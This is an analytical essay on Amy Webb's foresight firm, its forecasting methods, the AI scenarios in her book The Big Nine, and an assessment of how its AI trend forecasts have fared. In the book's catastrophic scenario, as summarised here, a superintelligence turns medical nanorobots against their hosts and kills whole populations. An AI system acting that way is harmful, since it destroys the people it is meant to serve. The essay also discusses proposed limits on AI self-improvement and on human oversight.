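# Amy Webb's Future Today Institute and its AI trend reports

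## The firm, its clients and its forecasting method

Future Today Strategy Group (FTSG) is an American consulting firm that practises strategic foresight, which means researching and describing possible futures to inform present decisions. Amy Webb, a former reporter for the *Wall Street Journal* and *Newsweek*, founded it in 2006 and remains its chief executive. It traded as the Future Today Institute from 2016 to 2025. The public knows it mainly through the Tech Trends Report, a free annual survey of emerging technology that ran from 2008 to 2025, and through Webb's books, including *The Big Nine* (2019), about the companies that build artificial intelligence.

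Corporate foresight dates from the late 1940s, according to Rohrbeck and Kum's *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (2018), and had a golden age in the 1950s around Gaston Berger in France and Herman Kahn at the RAND Corporation. Rohrbeck and Kum list Cisco, Daimler, Deutsche Bank and Siemens among the companies that have since built their own foresight units. Webb claims to have added rigour. According to NYU Stern's *Amy Webb*, her biography at the New York business school where she teaches, she pioneered a "unique quantitative modeling approach" to spotting change early. The weight the firm's AI forecasts deserve depends partly on whether its published method supports that claim.

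### From Webbmedia to FTSG

The firm began as Webbmedia Group and served news companies. According to its timeline, it published its first trend report in 2008 and widened its consulting practice to cover entertainment, social media and mobile in 2010. In 2016, with clients now well outside the media, it became the Future Today Institute and opened a practice for insurance and finance. That year Webb also published *The Signals Are Talking*, which introduced her method to general readers. The firm took its present name, Future Today Strategy Group, in March 2025. In *Our Next Chapter*, Webb (2025) explained that companies had cut their long-term planning from a decade to a quarter or two, while foresight work had become separated from day-to-day strategy. The new name is meant to show that the firm does both foresight and strategy.

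The start date of the report series and the firm's founding city are both uncertain. In the methodology note to its 2025 report, the firm dates the series from 2007, but that report was the eighteenth edition, which favours 2008. Some accounts say the firm was founded in New York, though its own timeline names no city. Penguin Random House's *Amy Webb*, a publisher's biography from the Webbmedia years, has her living in Baltimore, where the local newspaper covered her as a resident. Baltimore therefore seems likelier, although a founder's home address does not prove where a company started.

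### The business and its clients

The trend report is free to readers who fill in a form, and it is presumably the firm's best advertisement. Palatucci (2025) recalls in *Making the Most of FTSG's 2025 Tech Trends Report* that it once came out in print twice a year, until it grew too bulky to ship. The 2025 edition ran to about 1,000 pages in fifteen digital volumes, and in 2026 the firm replaced the report with the Convergence Outlook.

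Future Today Strategy Group sells speeches, workshops and advice. Its *FAQ* describes engagements ranging from a single session to projects of several months, priced by scope, but the firm publishes no rates. Webb has also led an MBA course on foresight at NYU Stern since 2015, and the firm runs an online course for designers with the International Interior Design Association. The firm seems to be small, since its 2025 report credits fourteen authors and contributors, including editors and designers.

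Webb identifies Schibsted, the Oslo-based group of digital consumer brands, as a company her firm advises. She cites it as an example of successful foresight because it anticipated that the internet might crush its advertising business and built a digital one of its own, but she does not say that her firm's advice led to that move. Other named clients date from the Webbmedia years. The American Press Institute mentions American Express, the City of Chicago and Time Inc. According to the Online News Association's *Amy Webb*, a 2013 speaker's biography, the American Express work concerned credit cards on mobile phones and the Time Inc. work concerned content for computers without screens. PRINT describes the Chicago job as the redesign of a library system. All of these details come from profiles of Webb, not from the clients, but they are specific enough to check.

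The firm's larger claims about its clients may well be true, but they rest on its own word. Future Today Strategy Group's *2025 Tech Trends Report* (2025) puts the firm's client base at "hundreds of companies and organizations". The World Economic Forum's *Amy Webb* describes the firm as advising "a significant portion of the Fortune 100". The Milken Institute's *Amy Webb* adds three White House administrations, Congress, the European Union, the United Nations, Brazil, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. A speaker's own office normally supplies biographies of this kind, and none of these claims comes with a contract, a date or a client who confirms it. Webb also said in 2025 that the firm consistently outperforms larger advisory firms, but she offered no measure.

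On its home page, Future Today Strategy Group describes case studies of work for an insurer, a luxury hotel business, a retailer, a pet food company and a toy company, among others, without naming any of them. One client received a ten-year roadmap that ranked more than 50 technologies. The outcomes are nearly always decisions, in which leaders agreed on a plan, approved an investment or changed their research priorities. No case study includes a sales or profit figure, or an estimate of what the company would have done without the advice.

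Some of the firm's clients appear in its trend reports. The firm discloses this in the 2025 edition and says it holds no equity in any company listed, but it does not identify which are clients.

### Signals, trends and the seven-step funnel

Webb's method had six steps in 2016, seven by 2022 and ten in 2024, but its vocabulary stayed much the same. A signal is an early, often obscure sign of change, such as an unusual patent or job advertisement. A trend is a measurable change that keeps moving in one direction, unlike a fad, which gets headlines and then fades. An uncertainty is a future condition that could go several ways and that present data cannot settle. A scenario is a detailed narrative of one way the future could unfold, based on both trends and uncertainties.

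*The Signals Are Talking* tells readers to watch the fringe for new ideas, look for hidden patterns, decide whether a pattern is a real trend, calculate when it will arrive, write scenarios and test them. Kirkus Reviews called the book a useful guide, but Publishers Weekly's reviewer counted three rules, six instructions, ten sources of change and two six-part acronyms, and found "a tangle of vague truisms".

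By 2022 the firm had turned the procedure into a funnel that alternates between widening the search and narrowing it. In the Future Today Institute's *2022 Tech trend* (2022), the steps run as follows:

1. Framing: settle the questions, the time horizon and the stakeholders.
2. Discovering: collect weak signals from as many kinds of source as possible.
3. Analyzing: look for patterns among the signals, using a checklist with the acronym CIPHER.
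4. Clarifying: ask how each candidate trend touches every part of the client's industry.
5. Calculating: work out the speed and direction of change, inside the organisation and outside it.
6. Planning: write scenarios that describe the impacts.
7. Action: choose a preferred future and work backwards from it to the decisions that would connect it to the present. Foresight practitioners call this backcasting.

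CIPHER is the most distinctive part. The Future Today Institute defines its six categories roughly like this:

| Category | What the analyst looks for |
|---|---|
| Contradictions | Opposing forces at work at the same time |
| Inflections | Events that mark a major turning point |
| Practices | New behaviours that are gaining ground |
| Hacks | Inventive uses that a tool's makers did not intend |
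| Extremes | Attempts to push a technology to new limits |
| Rarities | Highly unlikely or unexpected events |

For example, if nurses started using a consumer messaging app to hand over patients, an analyst could log it as a hack and later, once the habit had spread, as a practice. The firm notes in a companion page on Issuu, *Recognizing Patterns*, that contradictions, inflections and practices turn up most often, and that hacks and extremes tend to be either outliers or strong trends. The categories are so broad that an analyst could fit almost any piece of technology news into one of them. CIPHER may therefore help people notice things they would otherwise skip, but sorting alone cannot separate a trend from a fad. Analysts do that in the later steps, mainly through the calculation in step five.

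### The ten-step process of 2024

Webb (2024) presents a longer version of her forecasting method in *Bringing True Strategic Foresight Back to Business*, a *Harvard Business Review* article that the World Economic Forum (2024) republished. She offers the method as a remedy for corporate foresight, which she thinks has declined into workshops and "lightweight scenarios", with templates in place of research and too much reliance on a few experts. She recalls a telecommunications company whose foresight team spent months on acquisition recommendations that she and the executives found broad, obvious and out of date. The team had collected other people's research and interviewed its usual contacts.

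Her own process goes:

1. Detect signals through research, expert insight and AI pattern recognition.
2. Identify trends and score them.
3. Group the highest-impact trends into a few large themes.
4. List and rank the uncertainties.
5. Combine trends and uncertainties into hypotheses about the future.
6. Write scenarios for the particular people who will use them.
7. Use the scenarios to examine the organisation's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats.
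8. Set strategy, including decisions on products and acquisitions.
9. Execute it, with new roles and performance measures.
10. Monitor progress and adjust, then begin again.

Scoring a trend means rating its momentum, trajectory and potential to disrupt, using quantitative data such as market activity and changes in regulation. To identify uncertainties, Webb uses the list STREEEP + W, which covers social, technological, regulatory, environmental, economic, ethical and political factors, plus wild cards. The list helps prevent tunnel vision, such as when a software company thinks of technical uncertainties unprompted but may forget the ethical ones.

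In step five, Webb recommends two tools to reduce bias, one of which is the 2×2 matrix. The forecaster picks two important uncertainties, gives each a pair of opposite outcomes and crosses them to get starting points for four scenarios. A bank might cross strict or loose AI regulation with cheap or expensive computing power. The matrix makes people consider combinations they would rather ignore, such as strict rules and high costs together. It doesn't reduce bias in the choice of uncertainties, which determines the futures people discuss.

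The other tool is Monte Carlo simulation. Suppose an outcome Y depends on several uncertain quantities, Y = f(X₁, …, Xₙ). The analyst assigns each X a probability distribution, draws a random value from each, computes Y and repeats this N times. The share of draws in which Y exceeds some threshold c estimates the probability P(Y > c). The random error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so ten thousand draws are usually enough. More draws do not reduce errors in the input distributions, so if an expert guessed those distributions, the result is still a guess, though a more consistent one.

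Backcasting is missing from the 2024 list but returned a year later in Future Today Strategy Group's *How do we do what we do?*, where the firm reserves it for its more in-depth engagements. The newest version, in the firm's *Our Approach*, again has ten steps, but only the first four concern the future environment. The other six cover the client's identity, trade-offs, capabilities, roadmap, capital and governance. In 2024, about six steps concerned the future environment and four the client, so the firm has moved from forecasting toward ordinary strategy consulting, which fits its change of name.

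Webb's main worked example in the article is a bank that wonders how AI will change its markets. She begins with three trends: smart appliances are becoming normal in homes, new marketplaces let people sell unused computing power directly to one another, and demand for computing is straining its suppliers. Households could therefore earn money from their idle televisions, washing machines and phones. Buyers and sellers who do not know each other need someone to trust, and a bank could fill that role by running the secure network and handling the payments for a small fee each. The bank would then be treating AI as infrastructure it can help supply.

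This is a fresh idea for a bank and illustrates what Webb means by looking outside one's own industry, but it does not show her method at work. She scores none of the trends, names no uncertainty from STREEEP + W and gives no second scenario in which the market fails to appear. To estimate its yearly revenue, a bank would need at least the number of households taking part (H), the hours of computing each sells in a year (h), the price per hour (p) and the bank's share (f), giving R = H × h × p × f. A Monte Carlo simulation could handle this formula, but Webb supplies no value or range for any term. The price is the obvious weak point, because the AI work that strains suppliers runs mostly on specialised chips in data centres, and the processor in a washing machine is a poor substitute for them.

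### The claim to be quantitative

The press has repeated the firm's description of itself. ThinkAdvisor (2018) introduced Webb as a "quant futurist" who relies on "complex quantitative forecasting models". The firm publishes a fair amount about its procedure. The OECD (2020) lists eleven of its frameworks, free for non-commercial use under an open licence, including a scenario guide, CIPHER and a guide to calculating the "velocity of change". This openness seems slightly at odds with the firm's later description of its methodology as proprietary.

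In its 2025 report, Future Today Strategy Group says it draws on patent and trademark filings, scientific literature, investment flows, economic indicators, regulation, media coverage and online engagement. Its own system groups signals from these sources into themes, and analysts judge them against standard criteria before assessing each trend's trajectory, momentum and timing.

An outsider cannot check a score using the 2024 article or the 2025 methodology note, because neither includes the weights, the data behind any single score, or a comparison of past scores with later events. The criteria have also changed, from velocity and trajectory in 2022 to momentum, trajectory and disruptive potential in 2024, and then to trajectory, momentum and timing in 2025. Scores from different years would therefore probably not be comparable even if the firm released them. The firm says it uses CIPHER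 in regression models, but it does not say how well the models fit or which outcome they explain, though this is presumably whether a signal grew into a trend.

The most visible product of the scoring is a grid in the 2025 executive summary that crosses 19 industries with 13 technologies. It places each pair in a time band, from "now" to 7–10 years away, or marks it as of low relevance. The grid gives no probabilities and does not define what counts as an impact. The firm may well do careful quantitative work privately for clients. Its published method is structured expert judgement that draws on data, which is a respectable approach, but readers cannot distinguish it from the expert opinion that Webb criticises in others.

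### Scenarios and predictions

Webb has given different answers on whether she predicts the future. In 2017 she said that she forecasts the future and does not predict it, as the ONA Student Newsroom (2017) reported from a journalism conference. In the 2024 article she criticised that distinction, arguing that telling a chief executive that a scenario is a forecast and not a prediction makes it seem irrelevant and confuses people. A scenario, she wrote, "is a form of prediction". In her letter opening the 2025 report, she wrote that the report "isn't designed to predict the future".

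The last two statements are partly compatible. The 2025 statement is about a trend report, and Webb adds there that single trends are of little use until someone combines them with scenario planning. Her more general reply in both years is that the details of any prediction will change, and that the goal is to make better decisions now, whether or not the prediction comes true. In its FAQ, the firm takes a middle position and says it aims to be "directionally right".

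The reply is partly persuasive. A company that rehearses a supply crisis may cope better with a different crisis, and a warning that people heed can prevent the event it describes. But decisions still depend partly on accurate forecasts. A company that spends money preparing for some futures has less to spend on others, which hurts it if one of the others occurs. The 2025 report also contains many unqualified claims about the future, such as that adaptive robots "will transform industries far beyond manufacturing". Executives will read these as predictions, so it seems fair to check whether they come true.

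### Evidence that foresight pays

If foresight aims to improve decisions, the natural test is whether companies that practise it later perform better, but there is little evidence on this. For the best-known study, published in 2018, Rohrbeck and Kum invited 467 European multinationals with revenues above €100 million to complete a survey in autumn 2008. Of these, 135 took part and 83 gave usable answers.

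The survey scored each company from one to four on how much foresight it needed and how mature its foresight practices were. Need was the higher of two scores, for the complexity and volatility of the company's environment. Maturity was the lowest of three scores, for noticing change, making sense of it and experimenting in response, on the principle that the weakest practice limits the whole. Companies whose maturity matched their need counted as "vigilant" (36% of the sample). Those with more foresight than they needed were "neurotic" (16%), and the remaining 48% fell short by one level ("vulnerable") or more ("in danger").

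Seven years later, the vigilant companies had an average profitability of 16%, against an industry average of 12%. Their market value had grown by 75%, against 25% for the whole sample. They made up 63% of the companies in the top fifth of their industries for profitability and 24% of those in the bottom fifth. The results also suggest that a company can have too much foresight, since none of the neurotic companies reached the top fifth for profitability and their market value fell by 6% on average.

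The gaps are large, but the study is weaker evidence than their size suggests. Profit data existed for only 70 companies and market values for 42, so a few firms could change an average a lot. Rohrbeck and Kum treated any difference above 15% as significant instead of running a conventional statistical test. They did not control for research spending, past performance or ownership, and they acknowledge that studies with larger samples should do so. The starting date also matters because share prices in 2008 reflected a financial crisis that hit some companies much harder than others.

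They checked for reverse causation and found that in 2008 the high performers were less well prepared than the low performers, so good results had not simply paid for good foresight departments. This also means that many vigilant companies started from a low position and would probably have recovered somewhat anyway. But recovery alone would not put them ahead of their rivals, so the result probably deserves some weight as a correlation.

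The World Economic Forum (2023) cites this study in an overview of foresight research, along with one on organisations that planned jointly for the uncertainty of Brexit. Participants in the joint exercise noticed things they would have missed alone and felt more able to influence events, which is encouraging but is little evidence of better results. Webb was an inaugural member of the Forum's advisory board on strategic foresight, so its view of her field is not entirely independent.

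FTSG and NYU Stern's Center for the Future of Management are surveying organisations on how they use foresight and how mature their efforts are. Webb leads the project, called the *Strategic Foresight Study*, with Rob Seamans, the center's director. In June 2026 the study was still recruiting participants and had posted no results on its web page. The results will describe how organisations work, but a survey of this design cannot establish that foresight made them more successful. Rohrbeck and Kum measured practices inside companies, not the effect of hiring a consultant. Testing whether FTSG's advice helps would require comparing its clients with similar companies that hired another adviser or none, and neither the firm nor an outside researcher appears to have published such a comparison.

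## The three AI scenarios in Webb's book The Big Nine

FTSG's client scenarios are private, but Webb published three of her own in *The Big Nine* (2019), each following artificial intelligence to 2069. The title refers to six American companies that Webb calls the G-MAFIA (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple) and three Chinese companies known as the BAT (Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent). In an interview for GZERO Media's *Big Brother is Watching You*, she said she picked them because they hold most of the patents, attract the best people and design the chips and software frameworks that others use. She left out the Chinese manufacturer Huawei because it mainly supplies components.

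Webb argues that none of the nine companies is free to put the public first. The American companies answer to shareholders who expect quick returns, so they release products before they have studied the risks. The Chinese companies are nominally independent but follow the government's plans. She thinks the people who run these companies mostly mean well. In CXOTalk's *Emerging Technologies 2019*, she said the core issue was the lack of long-term planning in the United States.

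Webb expects the harm to build up slowly, as "a gradual series of paper cuts" (quoted on the review site Mal Warwick on Books). In one of her examples, software that screens job applicants rejects computer scientists who also studied theology or music, because their records look unusual. She traces such errors partly to the developers, who are mostly affluent men from the same few universities.

In *China and the AI Edge*, an excerpt from the book, Webb estimates that AI could enlarge China's economy by 28% by 2035. She also describes the city of Rongcheng, where adults start with 1,000 points, gain perhaps 30 for a heroic act and lose 5 for running a red light. Webb presents this as part of a national "social credit score" that China may export. This is weak evidence for her case, because China never gave its citizens a single national score. The system has consisted mainly of blacklists,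 company records and local pilots like Rongcheng's. In WPR's *Futurist Says 'Our Best Futures Never Come Fully Formed, Or Automatically'*, Webb said low scores had kept 17 million people from buying airline tickets. But those bans came largely from a court blacklist of people who had not obeyed judgments, such as orders to repay debts.

### Three routes to 2069

All three scenarios start from the same present and differ in the decisions people make. In Rotman Insights Hub's *The future of AI*, Webb says that everyone makes the best possible decisions in the optimistic scenario, people make minor adjustments in the pragmatic one, and they ignore every warning in the catastrophic one. According to Lifeclub's *The Big Nine Summary and Review*, she expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most tasks, in the 2040s. She expects superintelligence,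 which would far exceed human ability, by 2070.

In the optimistic scenario, Google, Microsoft and other companies join democratic governments in 2023 in a coalition that declares AI a public good (VentureBeat, 2019). The United States adopts a national strategy and funds so much research that the companies no longer need to focus on quarterly results. The companies make their systems work together and accept public scrutiny. Governments and companies also form the Global Alliance on Intelligence Augmentation (GAIA), which sets common standards.

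China stays out at first and loses influence as GAIA's members put economic pressure on governments that use AI for surveillance. Its economy eventually becomes so unstable that China gives up its authoritarian programme to join, according to ProSPER, a science policy group at Washington University in St. Louis whose members read the book in 2022. Meanwhile, AI helps to build cities and resettle people displaced by climate change. As AI nears human ability, GAIA and the companies limit how fast it can improve itself and require people to stay involved in its decisions. They want to prevent an AI capable of AI research from designing a better successor, which designs another, until people can no longer check the results.

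In the pragmatic scenario, the American companies compete for government money and put speed ahead of safety. Their products do not work together, so customers find it hard to leave. Automation replaces middle managers and creative workers as well as labourers, and profits go to investors and the best paid. The companies also merge. Morris's review, *The Big Nine*, lists a section headed "2049: And Then There Were Five", which presumably refers to the number of companies left.

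China, meanwhile, gains control over much of southern Africa and Asia, stops depending on Western trade and gives its soldiers brain-machine interfaces. It then exploits the poor security of American products. AI and Faith's *The Big Nine* describes lights going off at random, smart glasses failing and satellites drifting. Customers blame the manufacturers until security experts discover that the faults are connected. Even this middle scenario ends in conquest. By 2069 the United States has become the "Digitally Occupied States of America", where China can control banks, transport, hospitals and refrigerators.

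In the catastrophic scenario, the American companies build a social credit score of their own, which sorts people into digital castes. The companies never form a lasting partnership with the government and the armed forces. China expands into Latin America, becomes the leading AI power and shuts the West out of its systems. American medicine comes to rely on injected, AI-controlled nanorobots that lengthen lives. The world's population passes 10 billion while climate change reduces the supply of land and resources. In 2069 China builds a superintelligence that turns the nanorobots against their hosts and kills the populations of the United States and its allies.

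### Personal data records and Applezon

The personal data record, or PDR, connects private life to geopolitics in these scenarios. It is a single file of a person's purchases, movements, social contacts, school results, health and legal history. Webb regards the email address people use to log in to many services as an early version. In the optimistic scenario, individuals own their records and can withdraw a company's access. In the other two, the record ties people to one company's products, and they may struggle to use a bank or doctor on another company's system.

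"Applezon" is Webb's name for an operating system that Amazon and Apple create together in the 2020s, after Amazon fails to repeat its Echo speaker's success. She also told GZERO Media that she had modelled a future in which the two companies serve opposite ends of the market. Poorer households get cheap Amazon devices that monitor and nudge them, while richer ones buy Apple products and some privacy. An Amazon home might, for example, keep the garage door shut on a fine day because its owner could walk the mile to work. If only two or three such systems run everything, an attacker needs to break into only those few, which is how China can hold a whole country hostage in the pragmatic scenario.

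Webb thinks companies could pay people a fraction of a penny each time their data changes hands, partly to make up for jobs lost to automation. ProSPER's readers doubted that owning data would protect anyone. Webb expects people in the optimistic scenario to trust the nine companies and seldom withdraw access, and the readers thought a society in which nearly everyone hands over all their data would resemble the Chinese system she condemns.

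### Webb's odds

In spring 2019 Webb told Rotman's interviewer that the optimistic scenario had a 10% chance, the pragmatic one 50% and the catastrophic one 40%, and that the odds changed with the whims of the American president. She was more guarded in HuffPost's *Is The Answer To Facebook Google Amazon, More Facebook Google Amazon?*, where she said that the question involved too many variables to calculate and only that the pragmatic and catastrophic scenarios were much more likely than the optimistic one.

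The figures don't make sense for the stories as written. If the catastrophic scenario needs ten developments, from an American social credit score to lethal nanorobots, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even 80% is generous for several of them. The 40% figure makes more sense as the chance that people will make very bad decisions about AI, whatever the consequences. That claim is reasonable but hard to score, because observers will disagree about which decisions were very bad.

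### Recommendations to governments and companies

Webb's main proposal is GAIA, but she has described it in different ways. According to Axios' *The companies that broke AI may be the ones to fix it* (2019), she wanted an international body with enforcement power, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A few weeks later she told CXOTalk that GAIA would include companies as well as states and would not regulate. It would develop standards, correct biased datasets and model the risks of new systems. She thought China would take part only if its economy still gained, and the United States only if its companies avoided regulation that stifled growth. If China refused, the other countries would go ahead and use their combined economic power as leverage.

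It is unclear what GAIA could do to a member that broke the rules. Limits on self-improvement would need inspection and penalties, since a company that ignored the limits could overtake those that complied.

Webb recommends that the US government adopt a national AI strategy with a budget in the tens of billions of dollars, increase technical expertise among officials, and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on science. She opposes breaking up the companies as impractical and considers ordinary regulation too slow. Public money is central to her plan because it would let the companies do basic research without having to turn it into products immediately.

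Lew (2019), in *Amy Webb on the Future of AI*, writes that Webb advises the companies to slow down, spend part of the research budget on risk assessment, make systems interoperable and recruit a wider range of people. Webb also wants them to search their training data for bias, publish what they find and share the cost of replacement datasets. She argues that existing software could do much of this work, since researchers at IBM in India had already used it to find gender stereotypes in novels shortlisted for the Man Booker Prize.

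### Reception

Reviewers generally found the book readable. NYU Stern's *Professor Amy Webb's book, "The Big Nine," is reviewed* (2019) quotes the *Financial Times* as calling it clear, free of jargon and at times like a thriller. In Science News' *Nine companies are steering the future of artificial intelligence*, Maria Temming found the forecasts "unsettlingly plausible" but centred on Americans, and the closing advice to readers somewhat perfunctory.

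VentureBeat's reviewer liked that the book gives three scenarios instead of a single prediction, because nobody knows how AI will turn out. But the reviewer complained that parts of the worst case sounded like science fiction, that the book said little about how each company would develop, and that the scenarios focused on the Chinese government and barely mentioned Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The last complaint seems the most serious, since those three companies are among the nine in the title.

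Others objected to Webb's trust in the American companies, which she calls "our best hope for the future". Dylan Schleicher, in Porchlight Books' *The Big Nine*, admired her imagination but thought the companies' products were more likely to oppress people than to free them. ProSPER's members felt the three scenarios amounted to a cold war in which Webb excused American firms and condemned Chinese ones. They also noticed that she calls for diversity but has the United States, Canada, Western Europe and Japan lead GAIA.

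HuffPost's interviewer took this further and wrote that readers from anywhere else could only pick a side. The interviewer also questioned whether the companies were as American as Webb supposed, since Apple had agreed to store Chinese customers' data with a state-owned firm. Webb replied that democracy was a historical anomaly and that she doubted any technology would do away with nation states. She noted that Canada, India, the European Union and the OECD were proposing their own rules, but she saw this mainly as a failure to coordinate and asked how Google could operate under a dozen different frameworks. She preferred economic incentives that would bring the companies together.

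Her answer explains why companies would like a single set of rules, but it barely addresses the interests of a country such as India, which might reasonably want its own rules and a share of the industry. Webb said she did not think profit was the companies' only motive for working on driverless cars and health care.

### The nine companies in December 2026

The strongest public models now come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and only Google is among Webb's nine. OpenAI already existed when she wrote the book, but former OpenAI staff didn't found Anthropic until 2021. Her list also leaves out component makers, which was a mistake in the case of Nvidia because most developers depend on its chips.

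In a passage quoted in TechTalks' *The future of AI depends on 9 companies* (2020), Webb also predicted that within a decade the rest of the industry would "converge around just a few G-MAFIA systems". It largely has for computing power and funding. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it held about 27% of OpenAI. Amazon had by then committed $8 billion to Anthropic, and Google, another of Anthropic's investors, agreed that month to supply it with up to a million AI chips. Businesses can also buy Anthropic's models through all three companies' cloud services, much as Webb told CXOTalk they would come to buy AI.

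But a company can fund and host a developer without controlling it. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 without consulting Microsoft, although Microsoft's offer to hire him and his staff helped reverse the decision. Both developers also buy computing from several suppliers, which weakens each supplier's hold on them. Webb correctly predicted who would own the infrastructure, but she was mostly wrong about who would lead the research. Applezon has not appeared, and Apple chose Google as a partner for its AI models in January 2026.

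The Chinese half of the list has held up similarly. Alibaba remains a leading developer through its Qwen models, but newer companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu now compete with it. Here too, the older companies have invested in their challengers, with Alibaba and Tencent both backing Moonshot and Zhipu. DeepSeek is the clearer exception because it grew out of a hedge fund, which fits poorly with Webb's account of a state that assigns each field of AI to a chosen company.

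Webb was right to expect AI to become a central issue in the rivalry between the United States and China, though the signs were already clear in 2019, as China had announced its aim of leading the field by 2030. Her view that China was "dangerously far ahead of the West" has proved less accurate, since China's best models are some months behind the American ones. In her catastrophic scenario China locks the West out, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Chinese developers let anyone download many of their models.

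American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese open-weight models, according to a congressional report described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). The report calls this a security risk and warns that removing the models would take years. This resembles the dependence Webb feared in her pragmatic scenario, though nothing comparable to the coordinated attack she described has followed.

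No coalition like the one Webb imagined for 2023 exists. The nearest event that year was the Bletchley Declaration, in which the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to cooperate on AI risks. The declaration did not create a shared research programme or a body with powers over developers.

GAIA's limits on self-improvement now look like the most prescient part of the book. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Webb had a similar aim, but she expected the need to arise in the 2040s, as AI approached human ability. Amodei also relies on the kind of law she rejected. The proposed legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government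 block risky training, though Amodei opposes a general pause. The delay is modest, since it would allow four to six generations a year if building each new model took no time.

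## The Tech Trends Reports and how their AI forecasts have fared

The Tech Trends Reports forecast only a few years ahead, so some of their claims about AI can already be checked, and others can be by 2030. Most of the scenarios in *The Big Nine* can't be checked yet because they run to 2069.

### What the reports contain

The reports grew quickly. The 2019 edition had 315 trends, up from 225 a year earlier, according to VentureBeat's *Amy Webb highlights over 300 tech trends in annual report* (2019). The 2021 edition had more than 500 in twelve volumes, according to NISO's *2021 Tech Trends Report Released From Future Today Institute* (2021). The Future Today Institute's *2024 Tech Trends Report* (2024) had nearly 700 trends in sixteen volumes. The last edition, in March 2025, came with a separate executive summary.

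The 2025 summary presents ten takeaways. Each has two pages covering what is changing, how it will reshape business "through 2030" and what the firm's clients are doing about it. The summary then lists opportunities and threats, presents the grid of industries and technologies, and gives ten tasks for every organisation, such as requiring board members to understand technology.

The AI volume is more than 100 pages long. It includes a calendar of coming events, a list of people to watch and a chart that places 22 technologies on a scale from now to more than 20 years away. The rest is short entries on subjects from small language models to decoding animal calls. Most of each entry describes recent research and products, so the volume is a useful survey but contains few forecasts to check.

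### Ratings and scenarios in the 2019 and 2022 editions

The Future Today Institute's *2019 Tech Trends Report* has 44 entries on AI. It rates trends on an "action meter" that combines how certain a trend is with how soon it will have an impact. The four ratings are "act now", "informs strategy", "keep vigilant watch" and "revisit later". The firm had cut these to three by 2022, according to its *Macro Forces and Emerging Trends*, and reserved "act now" for trends that were already mature. The ratings are advice on what to do and don't translate into probabilities, so a rating such as "keep vigilant watch" is hard to prove wrong.

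The 2019 edition also has 48 scenarios, which the firm labels by tone, not likelihood, as optimistic (17), pragmatic (20) or catastrophic (11). In one, shoppers who value their privacy buy make-up and scarves that confuse recognition cameras.

In 2022 the firm had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write a scenario about the future of AI. Webb asked for an op-ed that sounded like science fiction but stayed factual. In her favourite of the several results, AI improves itself until it has answered every question about the universe. The scenario was a well-chosen demonstration of what language models could do, eight months before ChatGPT came out, but it has little value as a forecast because Webb picked it for its appeal.

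Webb did give odds in her talks at South by Southwest (SXSW), the festival in Austin, Texas, where she launched the report each year. In 2022 she described two futures for AI in 2027 (Dealerscope, 2022). She gave a 20% chance to an optimistic future in which AI content carries labels, people search by conversation, and governments have banned some biometric systems from public spaces. She gave an 80% chance to a catastrophic one in which nobody can distinguish AI-made images and videos from real ones, and anonymity is impossible.

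Forecasters often grade such odds with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so an 80% forecast scores 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it fails. Here it is hard to decide on o because the results are mixed. Conversational search has arrived, and since February 2025 the European Union has banned most police use of live facial recognition in public places. But AI video now fools many viewers, and companies still collect huge amounts of personal data. Webb's odds add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a mixed outcome.

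A year later, according to BBC's *AI*, she again gave the optimistic scenario a 20% chance, this time over ten years. The catastrophic scenario had become milder. It now involved less privacy, more power for a few companies and AI that misjudges what people need. She gave the same figure for a different period and different events, which suggests that it was based more on her mood than on a calculation.

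The clearest dated AI forecast in the 2019 edition was wrong. The firm expected people to use their voices for about half of their interactions with computers by the end of 2020. It told publishers and advertisers to prepare for voice search, where "first movers are likely to reap huge windfalls". In 2020 people still mostly typed and tapped. The firm may have borrowed part of the idea from Andrew Ng, who said in 2014, while at the Chinese search company Baidu, that half of all searches would use speech or images within five years.

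The same edition includes a better forecast, that computers would soon start to write software. GitHub released its Copilot coding assistant in 2021. But none of the 44 entries is about large language models or the transformer, the 2017 design behind them, though one is about capsule networks, which have since faded. Few people outside the field saw the importance of language models in early 2019, but the firm's business is to find such developments early.

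### Living intelligence

Five of the ten takeaways from 2025 are mainly about AI or the companies that build it. The firm doesn't say how to test them, but it uses the phrase "through 2030", so the end of that year is a fair deadline for judging them.

Future Today Strategy Group uses the term "living intelligence" for the combination of AI, advanced sensors and biotechnology in systems that sense, learn, adapt and evolve. The firm says this convergence is "already here" and that early movers will gain nearly insurmountable advantages. A fair test would be whether companies in several industries sell products that combine all three technologies and adapt to what they sense.

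Most of the firm's own examples don't meet its definition. Health companies that combine AI diagnosis with continuous body monitoring come close, but factories that adjust their processes and shops that respond to customers involve no biotechnology. One product that does meet it is a computer containing living human neurons, which the Australian company Cortical Labs launched in March 2025, mainly for researchers. Part of the idea is older than the name. In 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration approved an insulin pump that uses a glucose sensor to adjust its dose.

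AI has made more progress in biology without the sensors. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models can design new proteins, which usually requires specialised models. The firm was therefore right to tell executives to watch biology as well as chatbots. It is still unclear whether the three-way combination will become an important category of its own.

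### Large action models

The firm also says that action models are "eclipsing" language models. In the summary, a large action model learns from behavioural data that sensors collect and predicts what to do instead of what to say. The claim would be right if, by 2030, the leading AI agents ran on a separate kind of model trained mainly on behaviour.

They don't at present. The leading agents run on general-purpose language models that can also handle images. An agent typically works in a loop:

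1. The model receives the user's request, a description of the available tools and perhaps a screenshot.
2. It writes out an action in a fixed format, such as a click at a certain point or a command to run.
3. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result.
4. The model reads the result and writes the next action, until it judges the task complete.

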